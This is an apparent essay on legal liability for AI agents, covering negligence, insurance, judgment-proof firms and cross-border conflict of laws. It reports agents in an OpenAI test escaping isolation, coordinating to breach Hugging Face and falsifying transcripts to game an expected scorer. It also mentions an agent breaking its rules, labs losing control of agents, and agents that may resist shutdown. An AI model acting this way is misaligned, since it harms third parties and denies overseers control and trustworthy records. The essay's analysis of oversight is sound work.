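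AB 316 removes one defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The stranger would still have to prove negligence or another tort, and California's restrictions on pure economic loss would still apply. Defendants could still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that other people were at fault. The developer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen that a purchasing agent would engage another company's software, which would then cancel a third party's booking. This argument closely resembles the defence that AB 316 removes. Courts will have to decide how far to allow it, perhaps by asking whether the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm rather than the exact chain of events.

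Blaming the Singapore firm may help the developer less than it expects, because California generally lets a claimant collect all of its financial losses from any defendant who shares responsibility for them. That defendant then has to recover the others' shares from them.

Congress could still displace the state rule. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a federal duty of care for AI companies that would also override state AI laws.

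### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This works only if somebody can win a lawsuit against the creators.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson thought existing law should come first. He objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, because companies can use it to avoid responsibility. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.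 Brinsa adds that Ferguson thought audit trails had shown that supposedly uncontrollable systems were following instructions.

That description does not fit PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules. It may not fit the cancelled booking either, since probably nobody at the importer, the Irish company or the Singapore firm asked for the cancellation. A better reason to hold the operator responsible in both cases is that it gave the agent the access the agent used.

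Ferguson's position is also fairly narrow. In BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), he suggests liability for developers whose instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests result in hacks. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. As Brinsa explains, Ferguson thought a company providing a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. Koenig's *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026) reported in April that Ferguson had told lawmakers the agency should not oversee AI as a whole.

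His remarks do not have the force of law, but the FTC has since opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. An investigation may change how companies behave, but it would not compensate the stranger, who also cannot sue under the FTC's main statute.

### Whether existing law is enough

The case for keeping existing law starts with the people who build each AI agent, connect it to other systems and choose to run it. Negligence law already judges such choices by an objective standard, and judges have applied it to many machines that legislators never anticipated. Companies can also buy insurance and divide the risk by contract. A special regime for AI would need a definition of AI that might soon be out of date, and would invite disputes about which accidents it covered.

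Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion, with some exceptions. He argues that AI systems are legally tools, that tort law should encourage everyone involved to take worthwhile precautions, and that AI creates special difficulties mainly when a system is very complex or benefits outsiders. He would therefore refine the law in a few places, for example by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. When it is unclear whether an AI system caused a loss, he would have courts borrow from medical malpractice cases, where judges already deal with uncertainty about whether a treatment harmed a patient.

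The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is less optimistic, arguing that tort law traditionally requires a clear link between human intent and harm, which AI agents break by doing things nobody programmed or anticipated. This overstates the problem, because negligence has never required an intention to cause harm. Foreseeability is the more serious difficulty. Herbosch answers that the general type of output from existing systems is foreseeable, even if a particular output is not. But he limits his article to systems that perform specific tasks, and accepts that unforeseeability might matter for a more general intelligence. An agent with access to email, payments and other companies' agents can go wrong in far more ways than a scan-reading system, which can only misread scans. Few buyers of components, for example, would have predicted the cancelled booking. Herbosch's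 argument therefore weakens as agents become more general, though courts could still treat damage to other people's interests as a foreseeable result of giving an agent such wide access.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), focus on rules that depend on a state of mind. In the United States, for instance, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, which nobody can prove about a chatbot. Ayres and Balkin start from the premises that current AI programs have no intentions and that people should not escape liability by using a program for something that would make a human liable. They conclude that courts and legislatures should use objective standards, which are already common in tort law. Courts can ask whether the people who design and use AI took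 reasonable steps to reduce the risk, or they can treat those people as having had an intention that they may not have had.

If a court treated the cancellation as intentional, the stranger might recover the financial loss as if a human clerk had caused it. But the court would then be holding the Singapore firm responsible for a deliberate wrong that nobody there knew about. Asking about reasonable steps is fairer to the firm, but it returns the stranger to the problem of claiming pure economic loss in negligence. The court would also have to decide whether to compare the sub-agent with a careful clerk, who would not have cancelled the booking, or the firm with other careful operators, whose software might sometimes do the same.

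Judges also cannot drop an intent requirement that a legislature has written into a statute, such as the federal hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly suited to AI agents. University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is persuasive for offences that require intent, but it goes too far if it includes negligence claims, which do not require intent.

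Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a change to the hacking rules that resembles Ayres and Balkin's solution. Their bill, as Stanciuc describes it, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it also covers the operators of AI agents and provides for both criminal and civil liability. If Singapore had a similar law, the stranger's best argument might be that the sub-agent had hacked the carrier's booking system, depending on how it got in. If the carrier let anyone with a booking number cancel a shipment, the stranger might do better to sue the carrier.

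## What responsibility after the fact cannot do

Suppose the courts in Singapore are willing to compensate the stranger for a purely financial loss. The stranger could still recover none of the €400,000. The argument against relying on liability after harm has five premises, and any one of them can be enough to defeat a claim:

1. Nobody can identify the AI agent that did the harm, or the person behind it.
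2. The victim cannot prove what caused the loss.
3. Everyone involved took reasonable care.
4. The person who is liable cannot pay.
5. The harm is irreversible before a court can act.

People who trust liability more answer each premise with better records, a shift in the burden of proof, strict liability, compulsory insurance, or injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). These are good answers, but most of them depend on preparations before the harm. For example, a court cannot order a company to produce a log it never kept.

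### Finding the agent and the person behind it

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a Saturday morning in 2030. An AI app offers to speed up a user's slow home internet, and the user taps "Yes". The app's agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, creates 17 copies of itself. Some copies consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model, while cheap open-source agents called Qwens examine the router and nearby networks.

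Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, which may be a federal crime. According to the logs, something using the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised the connection, but nobody claims it as their agent. The Qwens, which had consulted an outside mapping service called MeshBoost, no longer exist. MeshBoost insists that its software only passes on what users send it.

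Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. *Thin* identity is the problem of linking an AI agent's act to a human being. The name in the log suggests who built the model but not who set the agent to work. That person could be the homeowner, somebody at MeshBoost or a criminal unknown to both. *Thick* identity is the problem of telling AI agents apart, by sorting all the copies, models and sub-agents into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. The original Claude and its 17 copies might count as one agent, because they began as identical software, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

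Anyone who might be liable for an AI agent also has a reason to make the problem of thin identity worse. They would prefer the agent's acts to be hard to trace, and copying a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identity matters. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will work. A court that wanted to penalise an AI agent would have to know which case applied. That is hard to know when agents from several companies work together, exist for only a few minutes, or gradually replace their models and memories. It is also hard because researchers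 can't reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings.

Better records would solve much of the problem of thin identity. If the carrier logged which company's account was used to cancel the booking, and a court ordered the carrier to disclose the log, the stranger would have the Singapore firm's name. A name is not always enough, because the person may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or impossible to find. The stranger would not need thick identity, because the claim is against the firm. Arbel and colleagues point out that a company can be responsible for an employee's wrong even when nobody knows which employee did it. Thick identity becomes essential only if the law penalises AI agents themselves. Arbel and colleagues favour such penalties and would impose them through a new kind of company run by AI.

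### Proving what caused the loss

Even if the stranger can name every company involved, each can blame the others. The purchasing agent may have asked only for the earliest possible sailing. The sub-agent may have found the ship full and looked for a way to make room. The carrier's system may have let anyone with a booking number cancel a shipment. The stranger's cargo would have sailed if any one of these steps had not happened.

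In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume a single AI agent with a known developer and a human who authorised it to act. In a *multi-agent system*, a coordinating agent chooses specialist agents, often from other companies, while the work is under way, and no human picks the combination. Harm may come from how the agents interact, even if none of them did anything harmful alone.

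Existing doctrines are poorly suited to harm involving several companies' AI systems. Product liability rules cover companies that assemble a product from other companies' parts, but they assume that somebody selected the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether a developer "assembled" a product when its software chose the parts by itself. Courts can divide liability among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each one contributed. California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it doesn't help a court choose among three companies whose systems all took part.

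Srinivasan says handoffs between agents typically go unlogged today, and would require a log of each one showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Most of the documents in Shi and DiFranzo's survey described records of what an agent did, but a company can keep excellent records of its own agent and have none of what another company's agent did with a request.

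Legislators could also shift the burden of proof. Srinivasan suggests, among other things, presuming that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This would give the developer a strong reason to keep logs, since it would lose without them. In the importer's case, however, it is unclear whether the "developer" is the Irish company that sold the purchasing agent or the US company that built the model. If it is the Irish company, the presumption would apply to a defendant that has only €100,000. A presumption against the company whose agent took the final harmful step would probably suit this case better, because that company, the Singapore firm, is the most likely to hold the records and the stranger can sue it at home.

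### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 suggests how much work it takes to reconstruct what AI agents did. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

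Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. METR says these agents were often unreliable and expects that some of their mistakes remain in its findings.

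The records had gaps. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though the falsifications METR found were only small experiments. The agents had expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts. Anyone who relies on logs should therefore keep them where the agent cannot alter them.

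METR also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR found OpenAI forthcoming and concluded that, apart from omissions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the findings. But METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some drafting and editing decisions. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation, including whether training had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

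The incident is weak evidence that victims will be unable to find the company behind an AI agent. The agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, about a week after the attack ended, so the incident doesn't test what happens when nobody comes forward. It is better evidence that working out which agent did what can be slow and expensive, even with the developer's help. The computing credits alone were worth nearly as much as the stranger lost, and the stranger has no right to enter three companies' offices and read their records. But the importer's case involves two known agents, not 1,200, and a good log of their exchange might settle the matter in an afternoon.

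### When everyone was careful

Suppose the logs are complete and show that the Singapore firm took every precaution a reasonable operator would take. A negligence claim against the firm then fails. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Wal-Mart employee attacking someone even though the company hired and supervised its staff properly. The law can still punish the employee, who knew about the plan and could have prevented the attack by not carrying it out, but no such person exists when an AI agent causes the harm.

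Kolt explains why the usual ways of controlling human agents work less well on software. A principal can offer a human agent a share of the profits or threaten a penalty, but money does not by default motivate an AI agent. Developers could train it to value its own resources, but that would give it a reason to put its own interests before the user's. Incentives also do not correct incompetence, such as when an AI agent gives a customer the wrong refund policy without any disloyal motive.

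Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work quickly and in large numbers, and because some of their decisions are hard to judge even afterwards. People often use an AI agent because it does something better or faster than they can, so they supervise it poorly. A second AI agent can monitor the first, but it can fail in similar ways, and people may trust the pair more than they should. Monitoring also only detects a problem, and somebody still has to stop it.

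Enforcement is also limited because dismissal and public disgrace are harder to use against AI agents than against human ones. Disgrace has no obvious effect on software. Switching off an AI agent may be very costly if a business depends on it, and some agents may resist being switched off.

Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about incentives, because nearly every goal requires money or computing power, and an AI agent that stood to lose them would have a reason to avoid liability. The Hugging Face agents give this view some support, because they changed their behaviour in response to the scoring rules they expected. But they responded partly by trying to falsify the evidence. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, like the twin who confesses for her sister. Penalties on individual agents might achieve little against such a group.

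Strict liability avoids much of this difficulty because it falls on the company, which does care about money. It would give even a careful company a reason to ask whether its sub-agent needs the power to cancel anything. But this works only if the company expects victims to identify it and expects to be able to pay them.

### When the defendant cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. For a company with $30,000, an accident that creates a $100,000 liability is no worse than one that creates a $30,000 liability.

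Suppose a seller of AI agents can spend €15,000 on a precaution, such as a human check before any cancellation. The check reduces the chance of a €400,000 loss from 5% to 1%, so the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) falls from €20,000 to €4,000. The check is worth having because it saves €16,000 on average and costs €15,000. Whether the seller buys it depends on how much of that saving the seller receives.

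| Seller | Expected payment without the check | Expected payment with it | Seller's saving | Does it pay €15,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and is always held liable | €20,000 | €4,000 | €16,000 | Yes |
| Has €100,000 and is always held liable | €5,000 | €1,000 | €4,000 | No |
| Can pay in full but is held liable half the time | €10,000 | €2,000 | €8,000 | No |
| Has €100,000 and is held liable half the time | €2,500 | €500 | €2,000 | No |

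The Irish company, with €100,000 in assets, would decline the check even if it were certain to lose in court. A rich company would also decline if half its victims never found it or could not prove their case. Courts could correct for that by doubling damages, which would bring the rich company's saving back to €16,000. Doubling would not affect the Irish company, which would lose everything either way.

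These figures assume strict liability, under which a seller needs at least €375,000 in assets before the check is worth buying. Under a negligence rule that required the check, €300,000 would be enough, because a seller that bought it would not be liable. Shavell proves that, in general, a lack of assets weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. Strict liability helps victims when nobody was careless, but it somewhat worsens the problem of defendants who can't pay in full.

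Compulsory insurance is the best-known remedy. If insurance is voluntary, the Irish company has little reason to insure against the full €400,000, because three-quarters of the premium would cover losses the victim would otherwise bear. If the law requires full cover, a fair premium is €20,000 without the check and €4,000 with it. The €15,000 check then saves the company €16,000 in premiums, so the company buys it.

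This works only if the insurer can see whether the check exists. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the company, now fully insured, has no financial reason to take care. In Shavell's analysis, compulsory insurance can then be worse than none, because an uninsured company at least risks its own assets. With AI agents, some precautions may be easier for an insurer to verify than others. An insurer can test whether software blocks a cancellation until somebody approves it, but it is much harder to know whether that person reads the request first.

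Other remedies have different drawbacks. A law could require sellers to hold a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that ought to be in business. A €400,000 minimum would exclude the Irish company even if it bought the check and could easily cover the remaining expected loss of €4,000. Courts could instead extend liability to a richer company that has some control over the risk, such as the US developer. Extending liability is promising if the developer can influence how its customers use the model, but otherwise it does little more than ensure that someone can pay for the harm.

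Finally, a regulator could require the check. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between regulation and liability depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. AI companies probably know more about their agents than a regulator does, which favours liability, but the case for regulation is stronger when defendants are poor or untraceable. Lawmakers can also use both, and *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that this is generally better than using either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

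### What insurers are willing to cover

A law that makes insurance compulsory needs insurers who will sell it, but *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November 2026, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered.

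Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), believes insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if people see a gap in coverage. Several other trade reports support the same trend, but they are weaker evidence of how many policies now exclude AI.

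The exclusions could matter a great deal to the stranger. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it might not have paid for a purely financial loss even without an AI exclusion. Professional liability insurance is more likely to pay, but an AI exclusion could remove that cover. Insurance against hacking might not pay either. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, point out that insurers spent years defining a hack before AI agents raised new questions. The Singapore firm's insurer might argue that nobody hacked the firm, since its own software made the cancellation. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too.

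Some companies see a business opportunity in this gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10 million. It wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that monitors the agent can see whether the customer takes precautions, which is the condition Shavell's analysis requires. But even if Harbor spent all $10 million on claims, it could pay for only about 20 losses the size of the stranger's, and a fault in one widely used model might cause more than that in a day.

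The stranger could also have insured against losing the booking. That would pay for the loss, but it would give the Irish company and the Singapore firm no reason to be more careful unless the stranger's insurer sued them.

### When the harm comes before the court

An insurance payment would not put the stranger's cargo on a ship that had already sailed. A court can sometimes prevent harm with an injunction, but somebody has to see the danger and ask for one, and the stranger knew nothing of the sub-agent until the booking was gone. An injunction would be more useful to the next customer, since a court could, for instance, order the Singapore firm to stop its sub-agent from cancelling bookings without a human's approval.

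California is trying something similar on a much larger scale. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on *public nuisance* law, which protects rights that a community shares.

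According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

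California's claims concern what the company did and told the public, so the state may not need to prove what each of the 700 agents did. It also doesn't have to show that it lost money. These are considerable advantages over an ordinary victim, but a state government is unlikely to bring such a case against a small Irish software seller over one cancelled booking.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return any money it improperly obtained and give up any resulting profits. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count them quite differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices could matter far more than penalties of that size.

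Such an order could prevent later attacks, but it comes too late for this one. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the state sued four months afterwards. An order also has to require something the company can do. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, an order to control them might achieve less than an order not to run certain tests until it shows that its safeguards work.

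## Delegation across borders

California is suing a California company under California law, and it can collect any penalty there. The supplier in Vietnam and the stranger in Singapore may have to pursue companies on the other side of the world, which raises four separate questions:

- *Jurisdiction*: which country's courts may hear the case?
- *Applicable law*: which country's rules will the court use?
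- *Recognition and enforcement*: will another country accept the judgment and help to collect on it?
- *Assets*: where does the defendant have money or property that a court can seize?

A dispute can be heard in one country and decided under the law of another, and the judgment may have to be enforced in a third. For example, a Dutch court can apply Irish law, but its judgment may be useless if the defendant's money is in Singapore. A well-advised claimant often starts by considering where the money is, because a judgment from that country's courts can be enforced there without being recognised by a foreign court.

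### Suing the importer for the price

If the importer refuses to pay the €65,000, the supplier's simplest course is to sue in the Netherlands. EU law lets a claimant sue a company in the member state where the company is based, and the importer presumably keeps its money there.

The supplier might prefer to sue in a Vietnamese court, but it would then have to enforce the judgment in the Netherlands. Without a treaty, a Dutch court would make the supplier bring a new claim. In deciding that claim, it would usually follow the Vietnamese ruling if the Vietnamese court had good grounds for hearing the case and had treated the importer fairly.

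The supplier's terms may also require arbitration. Arbitration is attractive across borders because more than 170 countries, including all five in this case, have joined a 1958 UN convention on enforcing arbitration awards. But if the sub-agent accepted the terms, the importer can object that nobody authorised the sub-agent to agree to arbitration. The importer could not make that objection if one of its employees had signed the clause when opening the account.

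### Why Rome I leaves out the agent's authority

Dutch courts use the EU's Rome I Regulation to decide which country's law governs most contracts. If the parties to a sale of goods have not chosen a law, the law of the seller's country normally applies, which in this case is Vietnamese law.

Rome I does not cover whether an agent can bind a principal to a third party. Giuliano and Lagarde, who wrote the official report on the 1980 treaty that preceded it, justified the same exclusion there by saying that freedom of contract was difficult to accept on this point. Parties to a contract can usually choose its law. If their choice also governed the agent's authority, a buyer with no authority could bind the principal to an order by choosing a law that made it binding, even though the principal never agreed to that law.

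The European Commission (2005) tried to end the exclusion. Its two other reasons for the original decision were that national rules had been too diverse and that a Hague convention on agency already existed. By 2005 only three member states had signed or ratified that convention, and national rules had moved closer together, so the Commission proposed a common rule. The German presidency's compromise text of April 2007 deleted the rule, according to *Rome I* (2007), a post on a conflict-of-laws blog. European Parliament's *Civil and commercial judicial cooperation* (2007) shows that Parliament's legal affairs committee also wanted to leave the question out. An Irish court and a Dutch court may therefore still choose different laws to decide whether the same order binds the same importer.

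### How the Hague convention fills the gap

The Netherlands uses the *Convention on the Law Applicable to Agency* (1978) of the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation that drafts treaties on cross-border disputes. HCCH's status page, *Convention of 14 March 1978 on the Law Applicable to Agency*, lists only four parties: Argentina, France, Portugal and, since October 1992, the Netherlands. Dutch courts apply the convention even when it requires them to use the law of a country that never joined.

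Under Article 11, the law of the country where the agent has its business establishment decides whether the agent's act binds the principal. The law of the country where the agent acted applies instead if:

- the principal is based there and the agent acted in the principal's name,
- the third party is based there,
- the agent acted at an exchange or auction, or
- the agent has no business establishment.

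Suppose the importer hires a buying agent with an office in Lyon. If she flies to Hanoi and signs an order with a Vietnamese supplier, Vietnamese law determines whether she has bound the importer. If she emails the order from her office, Article 13 treats her as having acted in France, so French law applies instead.

Article 1 describes the agent as a person, so the convention does not cover software acting alone. A Dutch court would first have to decide who, if anyone, acted as the importer's agent.

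| How the court sees the order | Rule it would use | Law that decides whether the order binds the importer |
|---|---|---|
| The importer placed it, with software as a tool | Rome I | Vietnamese law, if the parties chose no other |
| The Irish company placed it as the importer's agent | Hague convention, Article 11 | Irish law |
| The Singapore firm placed it as the importer's agent | Hague convention, Article 11 | Singapore law |

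Dutch law does not appear in the last column, although the defendant and the court are both Dutch. The supplier would then have to rely on the narrower common-law rule of apparent authority instead of the broad Dutch rule on appearances.

The importer and the supplier could avoid this uncertainty under Article 14, which lets one of them specify the governing law in writing if the other expressly accepts it. A human should give that acceptance, because acceptance by the AI agent would raise the same question of authority that the clause is meant to settle.

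A different law may govern the importer's relationship with its own agent. The two can choose that law. If they don't, it is normally the law of the country where the agent has its business establishment, unless the agent was mainly to act in the principal's country. The same law determines whether the agent could appoint a sub-agent. If the Irish company is an agent in law and its terms choose Irish law, the Dutch code's exceptions for passing on authority would not apply.

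### Where an AI agent has its place of business

If a court extended the convention to AI agents by analogy, Article 11 would point to the place where an agent with no business establishment acted. But Article 13 treats an agent that communicates by message as acting at its business establishment or, if it has none, at its habitual residence. Software has neither, so the two articles would not settle which law applies.

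A court could use the server's location, but a cloud provider may move the work between countries during a single order, and a deployer could choose a server in a country whose law it liked. The developer's headquarters are more stable, but using them would put millions of unrelated purchases under American law. The deployer's office is closer to what the drafters had in mind, since the people who run the agent work there. But the supplier may never have heard of the Irish company.

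Article 12 suggests a better answer by treating an employee with no business establishment of their own as based at the employer's establishment to which they are attached. By analogy, the importer's AI agent would be based at the importer's office, and Dutch law would apply. The supplier knows where the importer is, and the applicable law would stay the same if another company's software were also involved. But a court would have to stretch the text, because Article 12 requires an employment contract.

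HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026), a January paper by the organisation's secretariat, leaves open where the parties are located in automated contracting, which links to a country should matter when they have chosen neither a court nor a law, and whether traditional ideas about forming and performing a contract still fit. UNCITRAL's model law can attribute an automated order to the importer, but it does not answer these questions. The secretariat proposed only to keep monitoring developments.

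HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026) records that its members, meeting from 3 to 6 March 2026, agreed that the secretariat would continue monitoring AI and automated contracting, "subject to available resources", and report back in 2027. The members would have to decide again before anyone developed new rules. Even then, businesses could wait a long time for a treaty. The agency convention took 14 years to come into force. UNIDROIT has an ongoing project on regulating digital risks through civil liability, according to HCCH's *Overview of Conventions and other instruments* (2026).

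### Where the stranger can sue

The stranger can sue the Singapore firm in Singapore. If the firm loses and has enough money there to pay the judgment, the stranger doesn't need to seek payment abroad.

If the firm can't pay, the stranger may seek compensation from the Irish company, the importer or the US developer. A Singapore court can sometimes hear a claim against a foreign company, for instance because the damage occurred in Singapore, but it will consider whether another country would be more suitable for the trial. The stranger could instead sue each company in its own country. Under EU rules, if the claims against the Irish company and the importer are closely connected, the stranger may be able to bring both in either company's home courts.

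The Irish company might respond to a Singapore lawsuit by asking an Irish court to declare that it owes nothing, and the two courts could then disagree. HCCH has a draft convention on parallel cases like these. Its members will decide in 2027 whether to take the draft further.

### Where the damage occurred

Irish and Dutch courts choose the law for most tort claims under another EU regulation, Rome II. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences followed. A court departs from this rule if both parties are based in the same country, or if the case has a manifestly closer connection with another country.

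The stranger, the cargo and the ship were all in Singapore, so Singapore law would probably govern even if a Dublin court heard the case. The Irish judge would then have to apply the *Spandeck* test, which can allow a claim for purely financial loss. The locations of the operator and its servers would hardly matter, which helps victims considerably when an AI agent is involved, because they may never learn where the software ran.

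The rule is harder to apply when the damage has no obvious location. Suppose instead that the stranger is a Malaysian trader with a bank account in Hong Kong. The carrier's booking system runs on a server in Germany, and the cargo is waiting in Singapore for a customer in Japan. When the sub-agent cancels the booking, the record changes in Germany, the cargo stays in Singapore, the customer in Japan cancels the purchase, and the payment never reaches Hong Kong. A court would probably locate the damage in Singapore, because the missed sailing came first and caused the other losses. But because the loss is purely financial, a defendant could plausibly argue for Malaysia or Hong Kong, which would be much harder if the damage were physical, such as a fire in a Singapore warehouse.

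Online harm has raised similar jurisdiction problems. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) describes the "mosaic" approach of the EU's highest court, under which a victim can claim in each country for the part of the harm suffered there. An expert who testified to the European Parliament about virtual worlds preferred to let victims sue where their lives are centred. A single cancelled booking requires neither approach, but if a sub-agent cancelled one exporter's bookings in 20 countries, the exporter would much rather bring one lawsuit where it has its head office than 20 lawsuits, each for a fraction of the loss.

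### Taking a judgment abroad

Suppose the stranger sues the Irish company in Singapore, the company ignores the case, and the court awards the full €400,000. Irish courts traditionally enforce a money judgment from outside the EU only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted its court's authority. Selling software that engages a Singapore firm's software probably meets neither condition. The stranger could hold a valid judgment that Irish courts would not enforce, and would have done better to sue in Ireland from the start.

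HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) is meant to reduce this problem. Countries bound by it must enforce each other's civil judgments without reconsidering the merits if the case has one of the listed links to the court that decided it. They can still refuse on limited grounds, such as fraud.

Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, lists the *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* as in force for the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. HCCH's *2019 Judgments Convention enters into force for Andorra* (2026) reports that 33 HCCH members are bound, most of them through the EU. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, and neither Singapore nor Vietnam is on the list. The convention therefore does not help either claimant. Irish and Dutch judgments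 are already easy to enforce in each other's countries under separate EU rules.

Even if Singapore joined, the stranger could not rely on the convention's rule for injury and property damage, because it does not cover a lost booking. That rule covers judgments for death, physical injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property, if the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the country where the court sits. The stranger would need another link between the defendant and Singapore, such as a defendant who was based there or who had argued the merits there without objecting to jurisdiction. The convention also excludes the carriage of goods, which would probably rule out a judgment against the carrier and give the other defendants grounds to argue that the exclusion applies to them too.

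Even victims of physical harm caused by an AI agent may have difficulty establishing where the harmful act occurred. Suppose an agent on a server in Ireland sends a bad instruction to a warehouse robot in Singapore, and the robot injures a worker. The damage occurred in Singapore, but a defendant could argue that the act occurred in Ireland.

The convention would be more useful to the supplier if Vietnam joined. It covers a contract judgment from the country where the defendant performed or should have performed the obligation, unless the defendant's activities clearly had no "purposeful and substantial connection" to that country. A company could invoke this exception if its AI agent had picked a supplier in a country that nobody at the company had considered. The importer would struggle to invoke it because it had already paid two Vietnamese invoices.

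Even if a country recognizes a judgment, the claimant can reach only what the defendant owns there. In Ireland, that is at most the company's €100,000. The US developer is probably much richer, and many US states enforce foreign money judgments without a treaty, but the stranger's claim against it is weak. A stranger with a good claim against the importer could also ask a Singapore court to hold the components, if the importer already owns them and they pass through Singapore on their way from Vietnam.

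### How regulators reach foreign companies

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers if people use their systems' output in the EU. The Act would cover the US developer if it supplies its model in the EU. The Singapore firm's position is less clear, because its sub-agent worked for a Dutch company but sent the order to Vietnam and the cancellation to a carrier in Singapore.

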